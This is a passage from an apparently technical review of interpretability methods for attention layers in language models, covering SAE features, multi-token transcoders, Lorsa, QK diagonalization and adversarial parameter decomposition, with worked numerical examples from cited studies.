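| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

The order of the names is the same in all of these prompts, so order alone can't explain the result. But Kissane and colleagues' hypothesis that the signal depends only on which side of "and" a name is on seems too strong, because about a third to two thirds of the effect remained without the word. Name order may contribute too, or the heads may respond partly to other words that join two names. The result for "plus" fits the second possibility, as does a similar feature in layer 3 that responds to both "or" and "and".

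Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also found features that depend on "and", and their account explains how an induction head can produce the signal. At the second "John", the head attends to the word after the first "John". In "John and Mary", that word is "and", so copying it is enough to show that "John" came before "and". In "Mary and John went", that word is "went", where earlier heads have already recorded that a pair joined by "and" has just ended, and the induction head copies this record. In both cases, the head's output identifies the first "John", even though it had seemed useless as a prediction.

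The feature analysis also changes the description of the S-inhibition heads. Kissane and colleagues followed one path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9, and split the attention score for the second name into pairs of features. In "Mary and John … John", the main pairs lower the score for "John", as the heads' name implies. In "John and Mary … John", they raise the score for "Mary", so the head directs attention towards the right answer as well as away from the wrong one. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the scores across 100 prompts. The tracing method ACC++ later led to a similar conclusion about 9.9.

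A circuit of whole heads looks the same whether the signal is described by the names' order or by their side of "and". The experiment in which Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal also looks the same under both descriptions, because swapping the two names changes both properties. The more recent MIB benchmark still models the signal as position plus name, and Mueller and colleagues use the weights that Wang and colleagues estimated. That works as long as every prompt joins the names with "and", because the descriptions lead to different predictions only when the wording changes.

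### Joining attention features to transcoder features

Kissane and colleagues' recursive tracing can't pass through MLPs. Ge and colleagues solved this by replacing each MLP in GPT-2 small with a transcoder and describing each attention layer's output with an SAE. With the attention patterns fixed, every active feature is then a weighted sum of earlier ones:

a_u = ReLU(Σ_v k_vu a_v).

Here a_v is the activation of an earlier feature and k_vu is the weight of the edge from v to u.

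To find the part of the graph that matters for an output, Ge and colleagues score each feature by its activation times the gradient of the output. The usual method calculates all the scores and then deletes the low-scoring features. Their method, Hierarchical Attribution, deletes features during the backward pass, so paths through deleted features don't count toward the scores of earlier features.

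Suppose an early feature adds 3 to the output through ten later features, 0.3 through each, and the threshold is 1. The usual method keeps the early feature but deletes all ten later ones, so the early feature has no path to the output. Hierarchical Attribution deletes the later features first, so the early feature's score falls to zero and the method deletes it too. On 20 IOI prompts, graphs found this way consistently recovered more of the output than graphs of the same size from the usual method.

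Because the threshold is always positive, the method also deletes any feature that lowers the output on balance. An automatic graph for "Mary" therefore can't include the copy suppression features that lower the output for "Mary".

Negative contributions do appear in the small circuits that the researchers traced by hand. One feature in the output of layer 1 is active inside square brackets, and more strongly inside nested ones. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an earlier feature for "[" raises its activation and a feature for "]" lowers it, mostly through head 1.1, so the layer 1 feature keeps a rough count of open brackets. At "3", after the inner bracket has closed, the "[" feature contributes 314% of the final activation, and negative contributions cancel the excess.

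On IOI, Ge and colleagues compared "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the version that starts "When Mary and John". The two circuits used the same heads but completely different features. If "Mary" comes second, the model can mark it as a name that follows "and", and the name movers respond to that feature. If "Mary" comes first, the model hasn't reached "and" yet, so it can't mark the name this way, and the name movers instead respond to a feature that marks a likely main topic of the text. Ge and colleagues compared only one example of each order, and they caution that their circuits may not generalise to other inputs.

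Ge and colleagues describe the graph as strictly linear, without approximation. This is true of the edges, but not of the model that the graph represents. The transcoders explain 73% to 94% of the variance in the MLP outputs, and the SAEs explain 69% to 92% of the variance in the attention outputs. Ge and colleagues remove the remaining errors from the graph before looking for a circuit.

The number of parts also depends on how researchers train the SAE. For the attention output of layer 5, Kissane and colleagues' SAE has about 20 active features per token and recovers 85% of the layer's effect on the model's loss. Ge and colleagues' SAE has about 127 and recovers 98%. Both SAEs are reasonable choices, but they would give graphs of very different sizes for the same layer.

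### Limits of the unit

Attention-output features show what information arrived at a position and where it came from, but explaining why the heads attended to that source requires a separate method, such as QK attribution.

Each head's share of a feature can also vary between prompts. In the example with "Which" and "pass", head A supplied 3 of the 4.5 units, or two thirds. If it attended to "Which" with an attention weight of only 0.25 on another prompt, it would supply 1 of 2.5, or 40%, even though the feature and the model's weights were unchanged. Shares calculated from the SAE's weights don't vary between prompts, but they are only a proxy for the actual contributions. For the "Which" feature, one head looked important by its actual contributions but unimportant by its weight-based share.

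Another problem is that each feature writes in a single direction. Copying by induction needs a different direction for every token it might copy, so the SAE has to split it into many features. Kissane and colleagues found 586 candidates like the "board" feature in their two-layer model, about 5% of the features that were ever active, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for induction. A complete set for GPT-2 small would need a feature for each of its 50,257 tokens, more than twice as many as most of its dictionaries contain. Luger and colleagues suggest that such behaviours might be easier to understand as single units with many directions.

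Larger dictionaries have often wasted much of their capacity on features that never activate. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) traced this partly to how unevenly attention outputs spread over the available directions. By their measure, these outputs effectively fill about 60% of the dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Features initialised in random directions can therefore point largely towards parts of the space that the layer hardly uses. When the researchers initialised features within the part it does use, and also changed the optimiser, the share of dead features in a dictionary of one million features fell from 87% to below 1%. This makes large dictionaries more practical, but each feature still has only one direction.

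In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had tried adding attention-output features to their attribution graphs. The new nodes showed the layer and position at which attention had moved information, whereas the edges of the original graphs add up every possible route. The team found this "moderately useful", but less so than they had expected, because the added features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. They generally preferred learned units that each have a fixed mixture of heads. These units can also show what was active at the position the information came from.

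## Learned units that draw on several heads

The case for using units that draw on several heads depends on attention superposition, which would let a layer implement more attention behaviours than it has heads. Researchers first studied this in toy models, where they could choose how many behaviours the model had to learn.

### More phrases than heads

Skip-trigrams such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" interfere with each other only if they share a head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* examines what happens when there are more skip-trigrams than heads. One-layer transformers were trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams, all requiring attention back to the same token, occurred more often than chance. The models encoded each skip-trigram in at least two heads, which looked like superposition.

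Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), the team reported that two heads are enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams. With "keep … under wraps" as a third phrase, the solution works like this:

- Head A always attends to the current token and completes the phrase. It raises "mind" after "in", "bay" after "at" and "wraps" after "under".
- Head B attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels what head A wrote.

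If head A adds 4 to the logit for "mind" after "in", the total is 4 when "keep" came earlier and 4 − 4 = 0 when it didn't. A fourth phrase needs no extra head. The trained models were messier, with each head handling some of the skip-trigrams, but the team was no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. The apparent shortage of heads came from assuming that each skip-trigram needs its own head.

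Other researchers then built a task they called "OV-coherent", in which the current token is always the same and the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each text contains two signal tokens, each numbered from 1 to 4, and each of the ten possible pairs has its own answer. A head that attends to only one signal token takes no information from the other.

The trained model had two heads that prioritized the numbers in opposite orders. The first attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second attended to 1 if it was present, otherwise to 4, then 3, then 2. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which implies that there is no 2, and raises the pairs 3–1, 3–3 and 3–4. The second attends to 4, which implies that there is no 1, and raises 4–2, 4–3 and 4–4. The pair of 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise.

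A single head could solve the task, although this solution needs both. That head could attend equally to both signal tokens and let each add support to every pair that contains it, with a little extra for repeats, so that the right pair gets the most support. This requires a head with at least four dimensions, and the heads in the main experiment had five. A version with one-dimensional heads also solved the task, and it is better evidence that a model can be forced to split the computation across heads.

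In January 2024, Anthropic described a third toy model, which has superposition built into the problem. The researchers made up five attention behaviours, each with its own sparse attention patterns and a sparse OV circuit, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The model receives the five patterns and learns to mix them into two. It mixes the five OV circuits with the same weights. If m_f is the pair of mixing weights for behaviour f, the output before a final ReLU is

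Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) × (what pattern f moves through OV circuit g).

The model needs only the terms with f = g, and all the others are interference. Five arrows in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another, so there is always some interference. Five evenly spaced arrows of length 1 would each have dot products of 0.31 with their two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The learned weights formed a regular arrangement much like those seen when ordinary features are in superposition. This arrangement tended not to form when the OV circuits were dense, presumably because there is nearly always something at the wrong position that a dense circuit would read.

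A real head has to compute its attention pattern with a softmax, while this toy model is given the patterns and can subtract one from another. Luger and colleagues say it isn't clear that any of the toy models, including Anthropic's, captures something that real heads do.

### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues applied the same mixing rule to a real model. Their multi-token transcoder reads the residual stream at every position in a text and predicts what an attention layer will write. It can also predict the stream after the whole layer, including the MLP. Each feature f works in three steps:

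1. An encoder computes the feature's activation at every source position j, as an SAE would: z_j = ReLU(e_f · x_j + b_f).
2. The feature mixes the attention patterns of the layer's heads, using weights c_h that it learned in training. It moves Σ_j (Σ_h c_h A^h_ij) z_j to the receiving position i. One extra "head" always attends to the current position, so a feature can also stay where it is.
3. A decoder writes that amount along the feature's own direction.

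Suppose a feature has weights of 0.5 for head A and 1 for head B, and its activation at a source token is 4. If heads A and B attend to that token with weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the feature delivers (0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3) × 4 = 2.8. Jermyn and colleagues call the feature's list of head weights a head loading vector. It is the same for every prompt, unlike the head loadings in QK attribution.

The weights can also be negative. Many features had a positive weight on the current token and a negative one on the previous token. With weights of 1 and −1, such a feature contributes 0 if its activation is 3 at both tokens, and 3 if its activation has just risen from 0 to 3. The researchers weren't sure what these features are for, but suggested that they might detect changes, as edge detectors do in images.

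Transcoders with 100,000 features, trained on single layers of an 18-layer transformer, learned many features with clear attention patterns. One attended to whatever was surprising, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s or the first break in a repeating pattern of code. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known for induction, and several of these features often had nearly identical weights.

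### Tying each feature to one head

If heads share behaviours, features limited to one head each should do worse. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by training a version that kept only the largest weight in each mixture. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse, because they more often attended between tokens with no obvious connection. The team took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

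Redundant heads could explain part of the gap. GPT-2 small has three name movers that do much the same job. A mixed feature can describe all three together, while the restricted version may need a separate feature for each. That would triple the count even if no head were overloaded. Redundancy explains the drop in interpretability less well, since a feature tied to one name mover should still make sense.

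### What moves and where it goes

A multi-token transcoder jointly learns what to move and how to move it. One could also learn these separately, by training an ordinary SAE and then working out which heads move its features. That should work about as well if what is moved and how it is moved are independent in the model.

In the first of two comparisons, Jermyn and colleagues took ordinary SAE features and sent each one through whichever head moved it most in that context. The transcoder features looked slightly cleaner.

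The second comparison used one encoder with two decoders. One decoder reconstructed the original activations, as in an SAE. The other predicted the attention layer's output, with each feature tied to one head. Only the SAE objective trained the encoder, so the features were learned without regard to how attention moves information. They were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary single-head transcoder, and often attended broadly or had several unrelated meanings. This version's reconstruction was somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high, but comparable or substantially worse everywhere else.

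The researchers concluded that the information a head moves and the route it takes are probably coupled. The architecture doesn't link a head's QK and OV circuits, which are separate matrices, but training seems to. This favours units that specify both the information and its route over a dictionary of contents to which researchers add the routes later.

### Values from two layers at once

Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on value vectors to test whether attention behaviours also cross layers. They used layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. One SAE was trained on the joined values of all the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both sets. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. The team saw this as significant evidence that attention representations span layers.

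The joint SAE's smaller number of features may be weaker evidence that heads in the two layers work together than it looks. The values at layers 4 and 10 are linear readings of the same residual stream, and much of what is in the stream at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. A feature such as "this token is a name" could appear in both sets of values, and a joint SAE would learn it once where separate SAEs would learn it twice. That alone could halve the number of features, even if the heads in the two layers were unrelated.

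How the researchers combined errors may also have helped the joint SAE. They added the normalised errors of the two separate SAEs and divided by √2. If normalised error is the share of variance lost, two SAEs that each lose 20% lose 20% overall, but this formula gives 28%.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Multi-token transcoders borrow the model's own attention patterns, so they can't explain why the heads attended where they did. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to learn the patterns too, with a replacement layer of many simple heads. They penalised each head by

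(‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1,

where ‖·‖ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The exponent β determines when splitting a head lowers the penalty. Suppose β = 0.75 and every direction has strength 1. A head with two unrelated skip-trigrams uses two QK directions and two OV directions, so its penalty is (2 × 2)^0.75 ≈ 2.8. Splitting it into two heads, each with a penalty of 1, lowers the total to 2. An induction head that can make either of two matches and copy either of two kinds of content also has a penalty of 2.8, but splitting it would take a head for each of the four combinations, which would raise the total to 4.

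The approach produced some recognisable heads, but the results were always messy and the team couldn't get training to work well. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, made the problem easier by fixing the rank of the OV circuit at one. Their method, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of units. Each unit i has its own attention pattern A, reads one direction v at the source and writes one direction o:

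z_i = Σ_j A_ij (v · x_j), and the unit writes z_i o.

At every token, only the units with the largest z write anything. The units aren't fully independent, because groups of them share a QK circuit:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

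He and colleagues would have preferred rank-one QK circuits as well. But performance fell sharply when they gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads, so they kept the full 64 or 128 dimensions in each QK circuit.

Many of the units have narrow functions. Given "36+62=", three units in Llama attend to the first number. The first is active for numbers from 27 to 43, the second for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in the same way. In the conference version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also describe induction units that match characters within tokens instead of whole tokens.

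When a language model explained and then predicted the units' behaviour, Lorsa scored higher than SAEs of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. A Lorsa unit is therefore about as easy to describe as an attention-output SAE feature. Its advantage is its single attention pattern, which researchers can trace through its QK circuit even if the original model spread the behaviour over several heads. Lorsa units are now the attention nodes in the Qwen3-1.7B graphs in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

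### How many units are spread over several heads

For each unit in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues estimated how much of its output came from each original head, and counted how many heads it took to reach 90%. They give two different figures. The main text puts the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, but the more detailed appendix puts it at about half:

| Original heads needed for 90% | Share of units |
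|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

The 25% may refer only to units that need three or more heads. The figure also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another counts as spread over two.

One example is an induction unit that predicts "you" and draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, both of which are induction heads. The unit does cover two heads, but this looks more like shared work than superposition, because each head makes sense by itself. Luger and colleagues want a stricter example, in which a behaviour is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when one looks at several together. They suggest that such a behaviour might be found in the weak activity of many heads whose strong activity looks unrelated.

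The team that felt more confident in 2025 about superposition across heads and layers still had no confirmed case a year later. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has since proposed a case involving previous-token heads. The team's earlier confidence is compatible with the lack of a confirmed case, because it rested on how well dictionaries fit. Wang and colleagues note in their study of dead features that the success of dictionary methods, including Lorsa, isn't a direct test of the superposition hypothesis.

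### Matching queries and keys one to one

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to explain attention patterns directly, with a method they call QK diagonalization. It trains one encoder on a head's queries and another on its keys, and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same number:

s_ij = Σ_f a_f(q_i) b_f(k_j).

A softmax turns these scores into an attention pattern, which training compares with the head's real pattern. With 100 active features on each of the query and key sides, there are at most 100 pairs, compared with 10,000 in QK attribution, and each pair would have a single meaning, such as "surnames match".

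The researchers found features like this, including one for induction on surnames and another for syllables in words that start with C or K. But they couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. The method must at least do this to be useful, because singular value decomposition already splits the score exactly into one channel per dimension.

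Adding features to the dictionary didn't help, because about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect at every dictionary size. When the researchers trained the dictionary on one head at a time, most of the other features never became active. Training on all the heads in a layer did activate them, but half raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out.

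Jermyn and colleagues suspected that a reasonable number of rank-one pairs can't describe how attention patterns form, though poor training could be to blame instead. Lorsa also performs worse when its QK circuits are narrow, which supports their suspicion. The team then moved on to features with several dimensions on each side, where a match is a dot product instead of a product of two numbers.

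### Sharpening one head at a time

A small experiment gives more direct evidence that heads can depend on one another. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to label images. Each input showed two labelled images and then a third to classify, from the same class as one of the first two. By the end of training, the eight heads in the second layer had learned which label goes with which image, and they attended to the right label in the context and copied it.

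On average the heads all did the same thing, but their attention differed considerably on individual inputs. Their average attention to the right label also levelled off at about 0.8. The researchers sharpened the attention of one head at a time by lowering the temperature of its softmax. This improved performance when the other second-layer heads were switched off, but often worsened it when all the heads were active.

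Singh and colleagues suspect superposition, because the model has to store 12,800 classes in eight heads of eight dimensions each. They call the evidence preliminary, and a simpler reading is that the model just adds up the heads' attention to each label. Suppose that on one input head A puts 0.4 of its attention on the right label and 0.6 on the wrong one, while head B puts 0.62 and 0.38. The right label wins by 1.02 to 0.98. Halving head A's temperature lowers its 0.4 to 0.31, and the wrong label wins. On an easier input, the same change raises head A's attention to the right label from 0.8 to 0.94, so head A does better on average even though the heads together do worse.

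Either way, one can't judge such a head by how well it does alone. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with transformers trained on sequences whose hidden structure is known. The task requires several independent updates, and theory specifies each one exactly, but training fixes only the sum of what the heads contribute. If an update needs a weight of 0.6 on some token, one head can attend to it with 0.6, or one can attend with 0.9 while another attends with 0.3 and subtracts its contribution. In the trained models, some heads specialised in one update, some shared an update, and some contributed to several. A head could look meaningless on its own even though the group performed a precise computation.

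The study recovers that computation by combining each head's attention with what its OV circuit writes in the relevant subspace and adding up the results. This works well when researchers already know which subspace to look at, but in a language model they usually don't.

### One direction is too few for some behaviours

Like attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa give each unit a single output direction, so they also split copying across many units. Lorsa's induction units for Pythia, for example, include separate ones for last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Luger and colleagues note that succession, in which heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", is split in the same way.

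Clustering multi-token transcoder features by their mixture of heads gives no natural point at which to stop merging them. Features with the same mixture share an attention pattern and differ only in what they move, so each cluster could be a single behaviour, split across features, that moves many directions. Jermyn and colleagues expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, the sizes followed a smooth power law, however many clusters they asked for, and the same happened with the two-layer value SAE. Some behaviours do still seem to move more directions than others.

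Lorsa's groups don't solve this either. Units that share a QK circuit often have related functions, but He and colleagues found no clear connection between the units in some groups. Merging the units in such a group would recreate something like the original polysemantic head.

The QK side remains complicated even where the output is simple. To explain why a Lorsa unit attended to a token, researchers still have to analyse a matrix with 64 or 128 dimensions that the unit shares with many others. In the example configuration in OpenMOSS's documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, 65,536 units share 16 QK circuits, one for each head in a layer of Qwen3-1.7B, so each circuit serves 4,096 units. The documentation also strongly recommends initialising Lorsa from the original attention weights. A Lorsa layer set up this way is close to the original layer with each head's output divided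 into thousands of directions.

### A replacement can compute something else

Lorsa also learns QK circuits that the original model may not have. In one test on Pythia-160M, it left 11.2% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when training could adjust the original QK weights, and 12.4% when they were frozen. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something the original weights don't contain. If the new attention patterns aren't in the model, an explanation based on them may describe only Lorsa. Multi-token transcoders are safer because every pattern they use is a mixture of the model's own patterns, though the mixture may play no role in the model.

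The two-head solution for "keep … in mind" shows that a replacement layer can match a model's output perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes it. The replacement could have one unit per phrase, each attending from the second word to "keep" and making the right ending more likely. It would match the model's output on every text and be easier to read. But the original model moves no information from "keep". Attending to "keep" only makes head B stop cancelling head A. Patching would expose the difference, because removing the value at "keep" would break the replacement's prediction and leave the original's unchanged.

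This kind of check is easiest where researchers already know what the heads do. Luger and colleagues suggest trying the existing methods on a few early-layer heads that people can understand by inspection, such as the line-width head. A good decomposition should separate that head's three behaviours into different units.

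## Pieces of the weight matrices that cross head boundaries

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's existing weights rather than training a replacement layer. Singular value decomposition also does this, but usually one head at a time. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which treats all the heads in a layer together. When they applied it to a small language model, most of the pieces in the attention layers had weights in several heads.

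### Dividing the weights into removable pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. Unlike singular vectors, the directions of different subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions.

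Countless sums would satisfy this equation, so VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents at any token. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies every subcomponent by some number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact. If the importance is 0, training can scale the subcomponent down or remove it, and the predictions should stay the same. Other penalties keep the importances low and favour splitting subcomponents that serve several purposes.

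VPD requires the unimportant subcomponents to be removable in any combination. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. Without this rule, a decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text and counts as unimportant on all the others. This lookup table would pass a test that removes all the unimportant subcomponents at once, even though it would explain nothing about the model.

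Nobody can test every combination of removals, so training uses both random removals and an adversary, which uses gradients to search for the most damaging ones. An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict. If 50 idle subcomponents each add 0.1 and another 50 each subtract 0.1, their effects cancel, but an adversary that removed only the negative ones would create an effect of 5 out of noise. The evaluation therefore applies the same removals to every text in a batch, so the adversary has to find faults that many texts share.

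The test model has four layers, 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in the model's 24 weight matrices, of which about 205 are important at an average token. With all the subcomponents switched on and only the remainder of the weights missing, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the important subcomponents switched on, it rose to 2.94, roughly the original model's loss after 12% of its training.

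The decomposition is less robust than the definition requires. The KL divergence from the original predictions (0 would mean no change) was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 25 after 160 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore strongly affect the predictions.

Repeated runs also give different subcomponents. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's writing direction and its closest match from another run was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

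VPD doesn't seem to use more subcomponents when given more capacity. Across four runs whose capacities spanned a factor of eight, it used between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew, often by splitting one feature into several. In a direct comparison, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large, against 2.7% for VPD. The steady count is better evidence than this comparison, because a match required a similarity above 0.5 and many VPD subcomponents may have had no match at all.

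### Six subcomponents or 150

The adversary strongly affects the circuits that VPD finds. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. As in an ordinary circuit search, the researchers looked for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction with all the others switched off. Six were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. Some of them carry the information that "princess" is female through the attention in layer 3 to the position of "lost", and the rest make object pronouns more likely after the verb "lost".

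When an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary from the start returned 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under attack. The six subcomponents can produce the right answer, but they can't counteract the parts of the model that make other words more likely.

The six subcomponents also include none from the query or key matrices. With everything else off, all the attention scores should be zero, so the heads would attend equally to "The", "princess" and "lost". On such a short prompt, uniform attention passes on enough information about "princess" to give the right answer, but the six subcomponents leave out the computation that determines where the model attends. In the larger circuit, the same path includes a subcomponent of the key matrix that the model needs at almost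 every token. The researchers interpret this subcomponent as part of the model's general tendency to attend to the previous token.

The researchers think the same problem affects much of the literature on circuits, because most tests don't use an adversary. But the stricter test makes the circuit harder to understand. A person can read a circuit of six parts in a few minutes, whereas the researchers did not attempt a full explanation of all 150 parts. They also haven't settled how much robustness a good explanation needs.

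### Splitting a score into pairs of subcomponents

The model stacks its six heads' query matrices into one 768-by-768 matrix. A query subcomponent c has a single reading direction a_c for the whole layer, while its writing direction splits into six slices, q_c^h, one for each head h. A key subcomponent d likewise has a reading direction b_d and six slices k_d^h. Leaving out the small remainders, the score in head h is

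s_ij^h = Σ_c Σ_d (a_c · x_i)(b_d · x_j) (q_c^h)ᵀ R_(i−j) k_d^h,

where R_(i−j) is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens.

The first two factors measure how active the subcomponents are on this text, and are the same for every head. The last factor depends on the head and the distance. Suppose the two activations are 2 and 3, and the last factor at a distance of one token is 0.5 in head A and 0.2 in head B. The pair then adds 3 to A's score and 1.2 to B's. If at a distance of six tokens the factor in head A is −0.1, the same pair lowers A's score by 0.6.

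VPD and QK attribution both split attention scores into pairs, but VPD derives its pairs from the weights, while QK attribution uses features from SAEs trained on activations. One VPD pair can describe a match that occurs in several heads. The attention part of layer 1 (the second layer) has 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents in use. This gives 720 possible query–key pairs, compared with 768 channels from applying singular value decomposition to each head separately.

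Activations can be negative, and two negative activations multiply to a positive number. A pair could therefore raise the score for two unrelated kinds of match, one when both activations are positive and one when both are negative. The researchers noticed that some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on the sign. To describe a pair's usual effect, they used the typical sign of each activation on the tokens where the subcomponent matters, and plotted the interaction's strength against distance for each head.

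Their three case studies involve four pairs. The numbers are the labels that VPD gave the subcomponents:

| Query subcomponent | Key subcomponent | Where the pair directs attention | Heads most involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q316, almost every token | K329, almost every token | Recent tokens | Most, especially 1.1 |
| Q316 | K119, punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words | Earlier syntax boundaries | Nearly all |
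| Q308, linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" | K218, "it" | An earlier "it" | 1.3, then 1.5 |
| Q308 | K485, "there", "here" and "it" | An earlier "there", "here" or "it" | 1.3, then 1.5 |

### Attention to recent tokens

Head 1.1 places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, more than any other head in the layer. Several other heads also place substantial attention there, and the other 40% of head 1.1's attention goes elsewhere. Labelling head 1.1 the previous token head would be natural in a head-level study, but would leave out both of these facts.

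The model needs Q316 at 96.7% of tokens and K329 at 99.8%. Since both are nearly always in use, the pair can act as a general preference for certain distances. The interaction between them is strongly positive for the most recent tokens and weak or negative further back. This pattern is clearest in head 1.1 but also appears in other heads.

Removing Q316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no visible effect on this attention. But removing Q316 also removes its interaction with K119 and every other key subcomponent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the Q316–K329 pair. For a more specific test, the researchers subtracted only the Q316–K329 term from the attention scores on individual prompts. This eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been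 moderate or strong.

The two units lead to different interventions. Ablating head 1.1 would leave its neighbours' attention to recent tokens in place, and it would also remove whatever else head 1.1 does. Subtracting the pair's contribution targets one kind of attention in all the heads. Calling head 1.1 "the previous token head" fairly describes where that head attends most, but it is a poor summary of why the layer attends to recent tokens.

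### Syntax boundaries, "it is" and "there is"

The pair of Q316 and K119 adds a condition on the type of token, because Q316 is nearly always active but the model needs K119 at only 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation and similar boundaries. Their interaction tends to be strongest some distance back. Information about where the last boundary was could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, although the researchers didn't trace how later layers use it.

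The heads use this pair over different ranges. Head 1.4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, and heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back. Head 1.2 attends only weakly, to very recent ones. Head 1.1 mainly attends more to the current token when that token is a boundary. The role of head 1.3 is less clear. This could be described as one behaviour with several ranges or as several behaviours that share some weights, and the decomposition alone gives no reason to prefer either description.

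The query subcomponent Q308 shows why a subcomponent can be active without being important. It is highly active on most linking verbs, including the one in "she is", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. A query subcomponent affects attention only if some key matches it, and the two key subcomponents that match Q308 respond to those three words.

Both keys respond to "it", but K218 responds more strongly. In a sentence containing "make it probable", the pair with K218 made the model attend to "it", but the pair with K485 did not. The detector also sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

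None of these pairs determines what information the heads move, so the researchers checked which value subcomponents tend to be important when a given key subcomponent is important. K218 and K485 share four such value subcomponents, and a fifth is associated only with K485. K119 has at least 17. In a multi-token transcoder, by contrast, one unit specifies both the information and its route.

### What weights in several heads can establish

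No query or key subcomponent in layer 1 lies entirely in one head. The researchers call this weak evidence for computation across heads. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so a subcomponent will usually have some weight in more than one head. Q308, for example, has some weight in every head, but the amount is negligible outside heads 1.3 and 1.5.

A subcomponent can have large weights in several heads even if those heads don't work together. Suppose two heads have one-number queries, and the residual stream has a coordinate that always equals 1. The first head multiplies it by 3 and the second by 2. Stacked together, their query weights for that coordinate form the column (3, 2), which is a single rank-one subcomponent. Splitting it by head would give (3, 0) and (0, 2), but the model would need both at every token, and VPD penalises that. VPD would therefore return one subcomponent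 for the two heads even if nothing later in the model combined their outputs. Q316 may be an example, because the model needs it almost everywhere.

Each head also has its own softmax, so the same contribution from a pair can produce different attention patterns in different heads. Suppose a pair raises the previous token's score from 0 to 4 in two heads, and each head has only one other token to attend to. The previous token gets 98% of the attention in the first head if the other token's score there is 0, but only 27% in the second head if the other token's score there is 5.

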